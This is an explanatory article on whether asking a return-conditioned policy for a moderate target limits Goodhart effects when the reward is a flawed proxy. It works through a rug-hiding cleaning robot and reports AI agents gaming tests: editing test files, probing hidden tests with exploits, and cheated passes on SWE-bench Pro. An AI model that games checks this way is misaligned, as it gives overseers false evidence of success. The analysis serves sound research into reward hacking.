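# Whether moderate return targets limit Goodhart effects when the reward is a misspecified proxy

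## Proxy rewards, Goodhart effects and policies that aim at a chosen return

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that awards a program points for what happens at each step. Training then adjusts the program's policy, its way of choosing actions, so that it collects more points. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the reward function is usually a proxy, something easy to compute that tracks the real goal most of the time. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that such a relationship tends to break down once people use the proxy as a target. A policy that strongly optimizes the proxy can therefore score very well while achieving little of what the designers wanted.

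Designers can respond to a flawed proxy by writing a better one or by keeping it and aiming for a lower score. Some policies take a desired score as an input and imitate the behavior in earlier episodes with that score, so an operator who distrusts the highest scores can ask for 60 out of 100. Whether this helps depends on what happened in the episodes that scored 60.

### A cleaning robot and its dirt sensor

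*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies the problem in about the smallest task where it can arise. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and one disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt, one load at a time, and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty, so a cell covered by a rug counts the same as a clean one. An episode lasts 40 steps.

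A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its proxy return, U, is the total reward that the written reward function gives the episode, which in this task is the rise in the sensor's count from start to finish. Its true return, V, is how good the episode is by the designers' intended standard, which here is the number of loads that reached the bin. The cost, c = U − V, is the amount by which the proxy overrates the episode.

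Usually nobody can compute c, because nobody can compute V, but in the gridworld c can be found by counting. Dirt that the robot vacuums up and delivers adds one to both U and V. Dirt under a rug, or a load that the robot is still carrying when time runs out, adds one to U and nothing to V. Untouched dirt adds nothing to either. So c is the number of rugs laid plus any undelivered load, and Osei proves that this holds in every episode under every policy.

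Osei also ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The honest one finished with an average reading of 23.9 out of a possible 24 and delivered 3.6 loads. The one that hid dirt finished at 24.0 and delivered none. A network that Osei then trained on the sensor's reward alone, on a single fixed layout, ended up laying two rugs and delivering nothing. (The figures for that run do not quite tally. A final reading of 23 is a rise of three from the starting 20, and Osei's check of the identity lists a rise of two. The proof does not rest on the run.)

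Four patches of dirt allow only a narrow range of scores, so this example puts the same robot in an office with 100 patches, where U ranges from 0 to 100.

A positive c can be harmless. If the sensor overcounted by ten in every shift, c would always be 10 and the sensor would still rank the shifts correctly. Harm requires the proxy and the true reward to rank some pair of options in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) bases its test on such reversals. In its example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Harm therefore depends on how c varies across trajectories and, for return targets, on how it varies with U.

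### Asking for a return

Suppose the office has a year of logged shifts, produced by whatever robots worked there. The base distribution is the distribution of trajectories in such a log before anyone selects on score. A return-conditioned policy learns from the log to imitate past trajectories that had a given return. At run time, the operator gives it a target return to reach.

The standard example is the decision transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built by training the kind of network that underlies language models on recorded episodes. They labelled each step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode. The network takes the last few dozen steps as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and learns to predict the next action. At run time the operator sets the first return-to-go, and after each action the program subtracts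 the reward just received. A robot with a target of 60 that has already gained 15 therefore acts as the recorded robots did when they had 45 still to gain.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it is possible to write down what this procedure learns. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give it as

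π(a | s, u) = β(a | s) · P(u | s, a) / P(u | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the logged robots took action a in state s, P(u | s, a) is how often they went on to earn u after taking it, and P(u | s) is how often they earned u from that state at all. The policy keeps the old habits and reweights them by how often they led to the requested score.

In a made-up example, logged robots vacuumed the first patch of the shift 80% of the time and used a rug 20% of the time. Of the shifts that began with vacuuming, 5% ended with a return of 90, compared with 30% of those that began with a rug, so 10% of all shifts ended at 90. A target of 90 therefore raises the chance of a rug from 20% to 0.2 × 0.30 / 0.10, or 60%. If both kinds of shift ended at 40 equally often, a target of 40 would leave the chance of a rug at 20%.

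Ideally, setting a target of u means drawing a trajectory from the base distribution restricted to U = u. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal model as "a family of policies indexed by the target". Randomness in the environment causes departures from this ideal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the average shortfall between the return requested and the return obtained by ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and α is a lower bound on the share of logged episodes that earned the target. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the shortfall disappears, provided that the log contains some episodes that earned the target. The theorem concerns only U and does not involve V.

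In one of their small examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, while a gamble gives 1 with a small probability ε and otherwise nothing. A policy asked for a return of 1 gambles every time, because only gambles ever produced that return, but it takes the safe action when asked for 1 − ε. Slightly lowering the target improves the policy here even though the reward function is correct, so an improvement after lowering a target is not by itself evidence that the policy had been exploiting a bad proxy.

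Chen and colleagues varied the target return given to trained networks over a wide range and found that requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task they tried, with a nearly perfect match on the Atari game Pong and two simulated walking tasks. Practitioners mostly set high targets. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the usual initial target is higher than the theoretical maximum return. Deliberately choosing a moderate target therefore departs from the normal use of the method.

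### Four ways for the link between U and V to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort Goodhart effects by what destroys the relationship between the measure and the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If U is V plus a random error, an episode with a very high U probably had both a high V and an error that raised U. The office sensor misses some dirt in poor light, so badly lit shifts are overrepresented at the top of the rankings. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact measure. The effect is mild, at least when large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. A higher reading then still means a cleaner floor on average, but it overstates how clean the floor is. Lowering the target reduces the overstatement, but less dirt gets cleaned.

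Extremal Goodhart is failure because the proxy tracks the goal over ordinary values but not at extreme ones. In the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant offer, one relationship holds up to some threshold and a different one holds past it. Say that 80 of the office's patches lie on open floor and 20 lie under heavy furniture, where a rug fits and the vacuum does not. A reading of 80 is possible by honest work. Every point beyond it has to be a rug. This is the variant that a lower target could most plausibly avoid, since a robot can earn 70 without a single rug and cannot earn 95 that way. (It can also earn 70 with plenty of rugs, and gaming trajectories with middling scores need separate treatment.)

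In causal Goodhart, an action cuts the causal path between goal and measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has the best-known example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes. Taping over its camera lens would have the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones, but whether a lower target helps a return-conditioned policy depends on the logged data it was trained on. If no logged robot ever taped its lens, then in the ideal case no target will lead the policy to do so. If some did, the effect of the target depends on the scores those shifts received. Taping the lens at the start of a shift gives a score of 100, so a target of 70 avoids it. Taping it partway through can give almost any score, so a target of 70 may not exclude it.

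Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. For example, a contractor who operates the robots that fill the log, and whose pay rises with the readings, might scatter sawdust before each shift for the robots to vacuum up. This raises U but not V. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A lower target would help only if the contractor didn't know about it. Once pay depends on how close the readings are to 70, the contractor will arrange shifts that read 70.

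Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends partly on how one regards the robot. Tape on the lens is a causal failure if the robot is the designers' instrument, but an adversarial one if it is an agent with goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial" for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. It considers the models in its own experiments too weak to do this and warns that its results may not hold for stronger ones.

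### Low scores and common scores

People who recommend a "moderate" target may mean one well below the highest attainable proxy return, or they may mean a score that is common in the data, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call return coverage. From here on, "moderate target" has the first meaning. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide. For example, if shift scores cluster around 50 and become rarer towards 100, then 50 is both low and common.

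A moderate return may be rare in the training data. Suppose an office used two models of robot during the year. The old model scored between 20 and 35 on nearly every shift, and the new one scored between 85 and 95. A target of 60 is far below the maximum, but perhaps only a dozen of the 10,000 logged shifts ended there, either because a new robot broke down halfway or because an old one got hold of a stack of rugs. An operator who asks for 60 to be cautious gets behavior copied from those unusual shifts or interpolated by the network, while a request for 90 draws on thousands of ordinary shifts.

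Real data can have a gap between low and high returns. One benchmark dataset that Chen and colleagues used combines a million steps from a policy with about a third of the expert's score and a million steps from the expert. Nobody reports how many episodes fall between the two scores, but a gap would not be surprising. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a toy problem in which the only possible returns are 0 and 1, so no episode matches a target of one half.

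The distinction between low and common scores matters because the usual reasons for expecting safety apply to common scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal Goodhart problem as one that typical outputs avoid and that arises when optimizing too hard leaves the typical range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes strong optimization as pushing a policy into regions that were rare in the data used to train the evaluator. Those data may be quite different from the log used to train the policy, so a score can be common in one and rare in the other. These arguments support a low target only to the extent that ordinary episodes score that low.

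### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

Asking for a moderate return, such as 60, is one of several ways to stop short of full optimization. A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected score. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score clears some threshold. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, presents quantilizing as a way to make satisficing precise. A quantilizer's expected cost is bounded relative to that of the base distribution. Chen and colleagues built something close to a quantilizer as a baseline by imitating only the top 10% or 25% of their data, ranked by return.

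Like a satisficer, a return-conditioned policy does not maximise U, and like a quantilizer, it samples recorded behaviour in proportion to how common that behaviour was. It differs from both because it aims at a particular value of U, while they accept any sufficiently high value. It can therefore sample from any part of the base distribution, whether U is high or low there.

Two quantities matter among the logged shifts with U = u: the average V, and the share of shifts that got their reading by using a vacuum. A moderate target limits Goodhart effects if both rise, or at least stop falling, as u decreases from the top of the scale.

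## Why a lower target can help: expected true return at each proxy score

Let m(u) = E[V | U = u], the average true return of all trajectories in the base distribution with a proxy return of exactly u. In the ideal case, a policy with a target of u draws from those same trajectories, so m(u) is also the true return that an operator should expect from that target. Operators who could see this curve would set the target at its peak. The argument for moderate targets is a bet on the curve's shape:

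1. Over the ordinary range of scores, trajectories with a higher proxy return also have a higher true return on average, so m(u) rises.
2. Beyond some score, m(u) falls, because trajectories get that far mainly through large errors in the proxy.
3. A policy with a target of u really does behave like the trajectories that scored u.

If all of this holds, a target near the turning point yields more true return than a higher one. (Finding the turning point without seeing V is a separate problem.)

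Because c = U − V, the curve also equals u − E[c | U = u]. Raising the target by one point therefore raises the expected true return if the expected value of c grows by less than one point, and lowers it if c grows by more. Higher-scoring trajectories can thus have a larger gap between proxy score and true return than lower-scoring ones and still be better on average.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

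Suppose that V has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and that c is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². A trajectory with true return v can score u only if its error was u − v. Among trajectories that scored u, the relative frequency of each v is therefore

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/(2s²))

Collecting the terms in v turns this into another bell curve, with variance s²/(1 + s²) and mean

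m(u) = u/(1 + s²)

This is a straight line through zero that rises for every value of s. In the office example, suppose shifts average 50 clean patches with a standard deviation of 10, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5, so s = 0.5 and the slope is 0.8. A reading of 80 then means about 74 clean patches, and a reading of 70 means about 66. Both readings are too high, but an operator who asks for 70 to be careful gets eight fewer clean patches and no benefit.

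*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post that works through the same model, explains why the line stays straight. Under a bell curve, each further step above the mean makes a value rarer by a larger factor. Of the results at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high V and a fairly high error, rather than an extreme value of either one, and V contributes the same share of every further point.

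The line can slope downwards if V and c are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case with a covariance k between goal and error. In the notation used here, the slope is (1 + k)/(1 + s² + 2k). It is positive whenever the error varies less than the true return does, which is the case they analyse. With s = 2 and k = −1.5, however, the slope is −0.25. A robot might produce such data if each patch it neglected freed enough time to earn 1.5 points by gaming. Expected true return then falls as the proxy score rises, so there is no turning point below which to set a moderate target, and the best target is the lowest one available.

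### Errors that are usually small and occasionally huge

In the second case V is again standard normal, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 99% of trajectories and 10 in the other 1%. This is like a meter with no upper limit and a loose wire that makes the reading nearly meaningless on one shift in a hundred, when it can be far too high or far too low.

Within each group the earlier formula still applies. Ordinary trajectories that scored u have an average true return of u/1.25, or 0.8u. Large-error trajectories that scored u have an average of u/101, which is almost nothing. So m(u) depends on how many trajectories at that score come from each group. Proxy returns have variance 1.25 in the ordinary group and 101 in the other, and dividing one bell curve by the other gives the odds that a trajectory with score u had a large error:

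(0.01/0.99) · √(1.25/101) · exp[(u²/2)(1/1.25 − 1/101)] ≈ 0.00112 · exp(0.395u²)

If p(u) is the share that corresponds to these odds, then

m(u) = (1 − p(u)) · 0.8u + p(u) · u/101

The table gives the results, with the two groups as numbers of trajectories per point of score in a log of 10,000.

| Score u | Ordinary trajectories | Large-error trajectories | Share with large errors | m(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
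| 1 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 713 | 3.9 | 0.5% | 1.59 |
| 3 | 97 | 3.8 | 4% | 2.31 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 38% | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 3.5 | 96% | 0.22 |

Expected true return peaks at about 2.46, near a proxy score of u = 3.4. Large-error trajectories are almost equally common at every score in the table, but ordinary ones become rarer by a factor of about 600 between scores of 3 and 5. A target of 5 therefore selects mostly large-error trajectories.

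The highest score in such a log would usually be around 25, and trajectories with that score have an average true return of about 0.25. An operator who asked for the highest score would therefore get about a tenth of the true return of one who asked for 3.4. A target one point above the peak loses about 1.5 of true return, compared with about 0.5 for a target one point below it. If one in 10,000 trajectories is bad instead of one in 100, the peak shifts only from 3.4 to about 4.7.

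The correlation between U and V is 0.67 in this population, but it does not show whether the curve turns down. If the error were a single normal with the same overall variance, the correlation would be the same, but the curve would keep rising, and m(5) would be 2.22 instead of 0.22.

### What the tail theorems prove

Past u = 5, the curve reaches a minimum of about 0.06 near u = 6, then rises by a hundredth of a point per point of score. Nearly every trajectory with a score this high belongs to the large-error group. Errors within that group are normal, so the curve follows a rising line as in the first case, but with a very shallow slope. It would return to the height of the peak at a score of nearly 250, which is higher than any score a log will contain.

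Theorems about Goodhart effects mostly concern this far limit. In one part of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model optimization as keeping only trajectories with U ≥ t and letting t grow, much like a satisficer whose threshold keeps rising. They prove two results, both requiring c to be independent of V.

One result covers heavy-tailed errors, whose large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose that the true return V has a finite mean and that the error c is subexponential, a slightly stronger property under which a huge sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error. Suppose also that c has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, meaning that t^p · P(V > t)/P(c > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p > 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t], the expected true return when the proxy score U is at least t, falls back to E[V],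 the average without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The other result covers errors with very light tails. If P(c > t + 1)/P(c > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without bound.

The results split because the error distribution determines how much a higher true return improves a trajectory's chance of reaching a high score. To reach a score of 100, a trajectory with V = 2 needs an error of 98, and one with V = 0 needs an error of 100. If P(c > x) falls like 1/x³, the better trajectory is only about 6% more likely to get there, so selecting on the score barely favours it. If c is standard normal, the better trajectory is more likely to get there by a factor of around 10⁸⁶.

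El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a similar division for particular distributions, again with independent errors. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the weak law holds, and past a certain point the average goal stays constant, at about 0.99 in the example they plot. If the error instead follows a power law, the average goal first rises and then drops sharply to its value without selection. If the goal follows a power law too, the proxy remains excellent at the highest scores as long as the goal has the heavier tail.

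The office example can illustrate the weak law in a simple form. If every reading above 80 requires rugs and laying them takes no time, then m(u) is flat from 80 upwards, and a target of 95 is no better or worse than a target of 80. The higher target does harm only if the robot lays rugs instead of vacuuming.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that when errors have thick tails, even a proxy that correlates closely with the goal may be safe only for mild selection. By their rough rule, a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal can be used to select the top 14%, but no smaller fraction. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

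These theorems average true return over every score from t upwards, whereas a return-conditioned policy aims at one score. That difference is small in the limit, because if the average over all scores above t sinks to E[V], m(u) cannot stay above E[V] by a fixed margin at every high score. A more serious problem is that the theorems describe the limit rather than the scores anyone would request. The second worked case meets the conditions of the theorem for light tails, so its true return eventually goes to infinity, but a target of 5 still gives a very bad true return. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, since real reward models accept finitely many inputs and so cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense. They count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. The choice of target should depend on the shape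 of m(u) over attainable scores, and whether the tail is heavy or light is only a clue to that shape.

The available evidence on tails comes from language models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings of text, gave to thousands of samples. Scores for text from a chat model were roughly normal. Scores for random strings were roughly normal for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that gains from optimizing a learned reward model closely fit a theory in which the optimizer picks among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. If this evidence were complete, moderate targets would help little in this setting.

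### When the error depends on the true return

Independence means that knowing how clean the floor is gives no information about how wrong the sensor is. A robot that spends its shift laying rugs breaks this assumption, because laying rugs both lowers V and raises c. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the assumption more generally, arguing that a proxy usually tracks the goal in the domain that inspired it but can lose all connection to the goal elsewhere. In the commenter's example, smiling faces indicate happy people until someone mass-produces smiling dolls. The post also says that independence fails in practice, and suggests that complicated plans probably have both more variable value and more variable ratings.

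When the error depends on the true return V, light tails no longer guarantee a rising curve. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 for mediocre trajectories (V between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. They put the limit of the average true return at 0. The calculation gives 1, because noisy trajectories with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but their conclusion still holds because the limit is finite. At attainable scores, the curve has the same hump as in the broken meters example. It reaches about 0.91 at u = 1.7 and falls to 0.45 at u = 3, although none of the errors are heavy-tailed.

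This may explain why true reward eventually fell in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as optimization of a learned proxy continued. That decline should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely cause, though they allow that those reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, selecting for a high proxy score can be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Pushing the proxy up then drives the average goal to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which lighter-tailed errors do more damage, the reverse of the usual ranking. Their goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors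 occur mostly when it is close to 0. As the threshold m rises, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter-tailed error.

In all of these examples except the falling line, a well-chosen target matches or beats a very high one. Dependence mainly makes that target hard to guess, because the score at which the curve turns now depends on which kinds of trajectory have the errors.

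### Targets beyond the data

If no trajectory in the log scored u, the policy has none to imitate, m(u) is undefined, and the formula for the ideal policy divides zero by zero. This is the case for any target above the best score in the log. The trained network still produces actions, but they depend on how it generalizes. Given a target of 120, it might act as it would for the highest score in the log. It might also continue a trend, laying even more rugs at 120 if rugs became more frequent between 60 and 90.

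An extreme request may change a broadly knowledgeable model's prediction of who produced the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor that infers what sort of world would have produced an observation and continues from there. A model asked in 1990 to continue an exceptionally strong chess game should have predicted the moves of a brilliant human, while one asked in 2022 should have predicted those of a chess program. The better the requested output, the more likely an AI wrote it, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predicted AI might be dangerous.

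The inference works like the odds calculation for broken meters, but compares possible authors instead of error sizes. If an AI wrote one document in 1,000 but is 5,000 times more likely than a human to reach the requested quality, then about five out of six documents of that quality come from an AI. Hubinger and colleagues add that this can happen even if the training data contain no dangerous AI. The model only has to assign some probability to one existing, and a sufficiently improbable request can make that the best explanation. They say the danger arises when a request exceeds what humans are likely to do by default, which is a reason to ask for less.

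Their argument is mostly conceptual. They give the example of GPT-3.5 ending an article about AI by saying that an AI had written it, but caution that fine-tuning may have produced the remark. A small network trained only on robot logs has no general idea of authors, though it can learn that different robots filled different parts of the log. Both problems arise because a target is rare in the logs, not because it is high, so a target of 60 can be almost as unfamiliar as one of 120 if hardly any logged shifts scored near 60.

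An operator can avoid unfamiliar targets by checking how many logged trajectories scored near u, which requires no knowledge of V. The argument for aiming below a well-represented high score depends on the claim that large errors at high scores make the curve turn down, and the operator has no such check for that claim. In the second worked case, nearly three quarters of the trajectories with large upward errors scored above 3.4, and at 3.4 itself honest trajectories outnumbered the rest by about nine to one. A lower target helps to the extent that large errors are concentrated above it, and it loses that advantage if they are concentrated at middling scores.

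## Gaming trajectories that score in the middle

In the example with broken meters, a lower target helped because ordinary trajectories became rare at high scores, while trajectories with large errors did not. A lower target may not help against gaming trajectories, which earn their proxy return largely by exploiting a flaw in the proxy. A robot that hides dirt under rugs can stop after 60 patches as easily as after 100. The danger of a target therefore depends on its gaming share, the fraction of the trajectories it selects that are gaming trajectories.

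### The gaming share at a given score

Let e be the base rate of gaming, the fraction of all logged trajectories that are gaming trajectories. Let h(u) be the density of proxy returns among gaming trajectories and g(u) the density among honest ones. In a log of N trajectories, there are about N·e·h(u) gaming trajectories per point of score near u, and about N·(1 − e)·g(u) honest ones. Dividing the gaming trajectories by the total cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

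gaming share at u = e·h(u) / (e·h(u) + (1 − e)·g(u))

The odds of gaming to honest trajectories have a simpler form:

odds at u = e/(1 − e) · h(u)/g(u)

The gaming share depends on the target score u only through the ratio h(u)/g(u), so a lower target doesn't by itself make gaming rarer. Moving the target from 95 to 60 reduces the gaming share if h/g is smaller at 60 than at 95, and increases it if h/g is larger. Because h and g each add up to 1 over the whole scale, if the gaming share is below the base rate at some targets, it must be above the base rate at others.

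Two hypothetical offices each have a log of 10,000 shifts. In 100 of each office's shifts, the robot gamed its score by laying rugs instead of vacuuming. The 9,900 honest shifts have the same scores in both offices: 300 scored between 55 and 65, five scored between 95 and 100, and most of the rest scored below 55. The first office has unlimited rugs, so a robot that lays them usually covers everything. Of its 100 gaming shifts, 90 scored between 95 and 100 and two scored between 55 and 65. In the second office, each robot carries only about 60 rugs, so 90 gaming shifts scored between 55 and 65 and none scored above 95.

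| Score | Honest shifts | Gaming shifts, unlimited rugs | Gaming share | Gaming shifts, 60 rugs each | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–65 | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 90 | 23% |
| 95–100 | 5 | 90 | 95% | 0 | 0% |

The formula gives the same results. With unlimited rugs, 90% of gaming shifts but only 5 in 9,900 honest ones scored near the top, so the odds that a shift scoring there was gaming are (0.01/0.99) × 0.9/(5/9,900), or 18 to 1. Both offices have the same base rate of gaming and the same honest robots, but a target of 60 nearly eliminates gaming in one and introduces it in the other.

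The effect on true return is just as large. Say that an honest shift is worth its score and a gaming shift is worth nothing. With unlimited rugs, a target of 60 then yields an average true return of about 60, and a target of 97 yields about 5. With 60 rugs per robot, a target of 60 yields about 46, while a target of 97 yields 97. (Five shifts are very few to learn from, so a trained network might not reproduce them.)

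### How gaming trajectories get middling scores

An agent may use an exploit for only part of an episode. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that on one task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long software tasks, includes an audit that treats such behavior as a matter of degree. A language model helped give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score. Honest engineering gets about 0, a first exploit-like action such as reading a solution file gets about 0.3, and finished work that deliberately bypasses the checks gets 0.85 or more.

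In a constructed example, a robot can vacuum 50 patches in a full shift or cover 100 with rugs in the same time. If it switches to rugs with a fraction f of the shift left, it scores 50 + 50f and cleans 50 − 50f patches. At a score of 60 it has vacuumed 40 patches and covered 20, and at a score of 90 it has vacuumed 10 and covered 80. If it switches at a random moment, one in five such shifts scores between 55 and 65. Partial exploits can therefore reach middling scores, but they do less damage there than at high scores, so a lower target still helps. Whether these shifts count as gaming depends on the definition. If gaming means getting more than half the score from rugs, only shifts that score above about 67 qualify.

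Other exploits can earn only a limited score, as with the limited stock of rugs. In τ-bench-Airline, a test of AI agents that handle requests from airline customers, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring counts an empty response to those as a success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that always returns nothing passes 38% of the tasks, slightly more than the 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. A score of 38% is unremarkable for this test. The results in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) include 10% for an agent built on DeepSeek R1, 30% for one using GPT-5 and 54% for one using Claude Opus 4.1.

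An operator who asked for 38% from a log of such runs could get the agent that does nothing, while one who asked for 54% would get an agent that had completed at least some of the possible tasks. The higher target is safer here because the exploit alone cannot produce a score above its ceiling, so h(u) falls to zero there even where g(u) does not. But many exploits have no such ceiling. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without resolving any of its tasks.

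When each extra point of gaming takes effort, whoever is gaming a score has reason to stop once it is good enough. New York's Regents examinations, which students must pass to graduate from high school, are a well-documented case. They are scored from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65, and for years teachers graded exams from their own school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) shows that teachers systematically raised scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff.

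Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores around the cutoffs, and compared the curve with the actual counts. There were fewer exams than the curve predicted just below 55 and 65, and more at or just above those scores. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated about 6% of all exams in the core subjects, but 44% of those within reach of a cutoff. They found only a small amount of manipulation around 75 and 85, where less was at stake.

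Teachers seem to have avoided the more laborious changes. On the English exam, one extra point on an essay usually raised the final score by four, so an exam at 61 to 64 needed one generous mark to reach 65, while an exam at 60 needed two. The counts suggest that teachers were more reluctant to make two changes. A 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple choice, so a teacher would have had to alter an answer to raise the score. It shows the same jumps at 55 and 65, but significantly less manipulation than similar exams.

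Gaming of this kind can account for most of the results at one middling score and almost none at nearby scores. Suppose that without manipulation there would be 100 exams at each score from 60 to 65, and that teachers raise 44% of those below 65 to exactly 65. There would then be 220 inflated exams and 100 genuine ones at 65, so 69% of the exams at that score would be gamed, compared with none at 70. A customary pass mark can therefore be a bad choice for a moderate target, because gaming will cluster there if people or programs produced the data while trying to reach that mark.

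The proxy may also omit a harm completely. Suppose some office robots vacuum up papers that have fallen on the floor. The sensor measures only dirt, so these robots may score no differently from the careful ones. Then h(u) = g(u), and the gaming share equals e at every target. These robots aren't strictly exploiting anything, but the arithmetic is the same. If each cleaned patch carries a fixed risk of losing a paper, a lower target saves some papers, but only because the robot cleans less.

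Software tests omit things in this way. SWE-bench Verified checks an agent's repair of a program by running a set of tests, which can miss important edge cases and pass an incorrect repair. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were incorrect as a result. Aiming for a lower total would not make the tests cover the missing cases.

### Pass/fail rewards

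When an episode can only pass or fail, U is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no scores in between. A cheated pass scores the same as an honest one. With a target of 0, the operator would be asking for failures, so they have to set the target to 1 and accept whatever share of passes come from gaming.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which this share is easy to measure. A language model has to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a given value. It writes the expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct for the original problem. A cheat is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. For more ordinary programming problems, the paper measures cheating as a fraction of the solutions that pass the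 visible tests. Counting all attempts would give a model that fails every test a cheating rate of zero.

If every gaming attempt passes, then h(1) = 1 and the formula becomes

gaming share among passes = e / (e + (1 − e)·g(1))

where g(1) is the pass rate of honest attempts. With gaming in 1% of attempts, the share is about 1% if honest attempts pass 90% of the time, and about 50% if they pass 1% of the time. Cheating can therefore account for half of the passes on the hardest tasks even if agents cheat no more often there than elsewhere.

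The share of passes that involve gaming also varies widely between agents. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 passing runs for cheating. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. These are shares of tasks, and a task counted if at least one of its passes involved cheating.

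Luo and colleagues warn that the models did not all run under the same conditions, so the figures do not rank the models by honesty. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains little of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because the figure for Fable 5 is still 67% on the 36 tasks used for Fable 5.1. Every such run has a score of 1 in an operator's log, so no choice of target can separate the honest passes from the others.

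A total over many pass/fail tasks can take middling values. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 60 tasks out of 100, and in some runs it cheats on the other 40. Its honest runs total 60 and its cheating runs total 100, so a target of 60 selects the honest ones. But a weaker agent that solves 20 tasks and cheats on another 40 also totals 60. If the log contains both agents, a target of 60 selects the first agent's honest runs along with the weaker agent's cheating runs.

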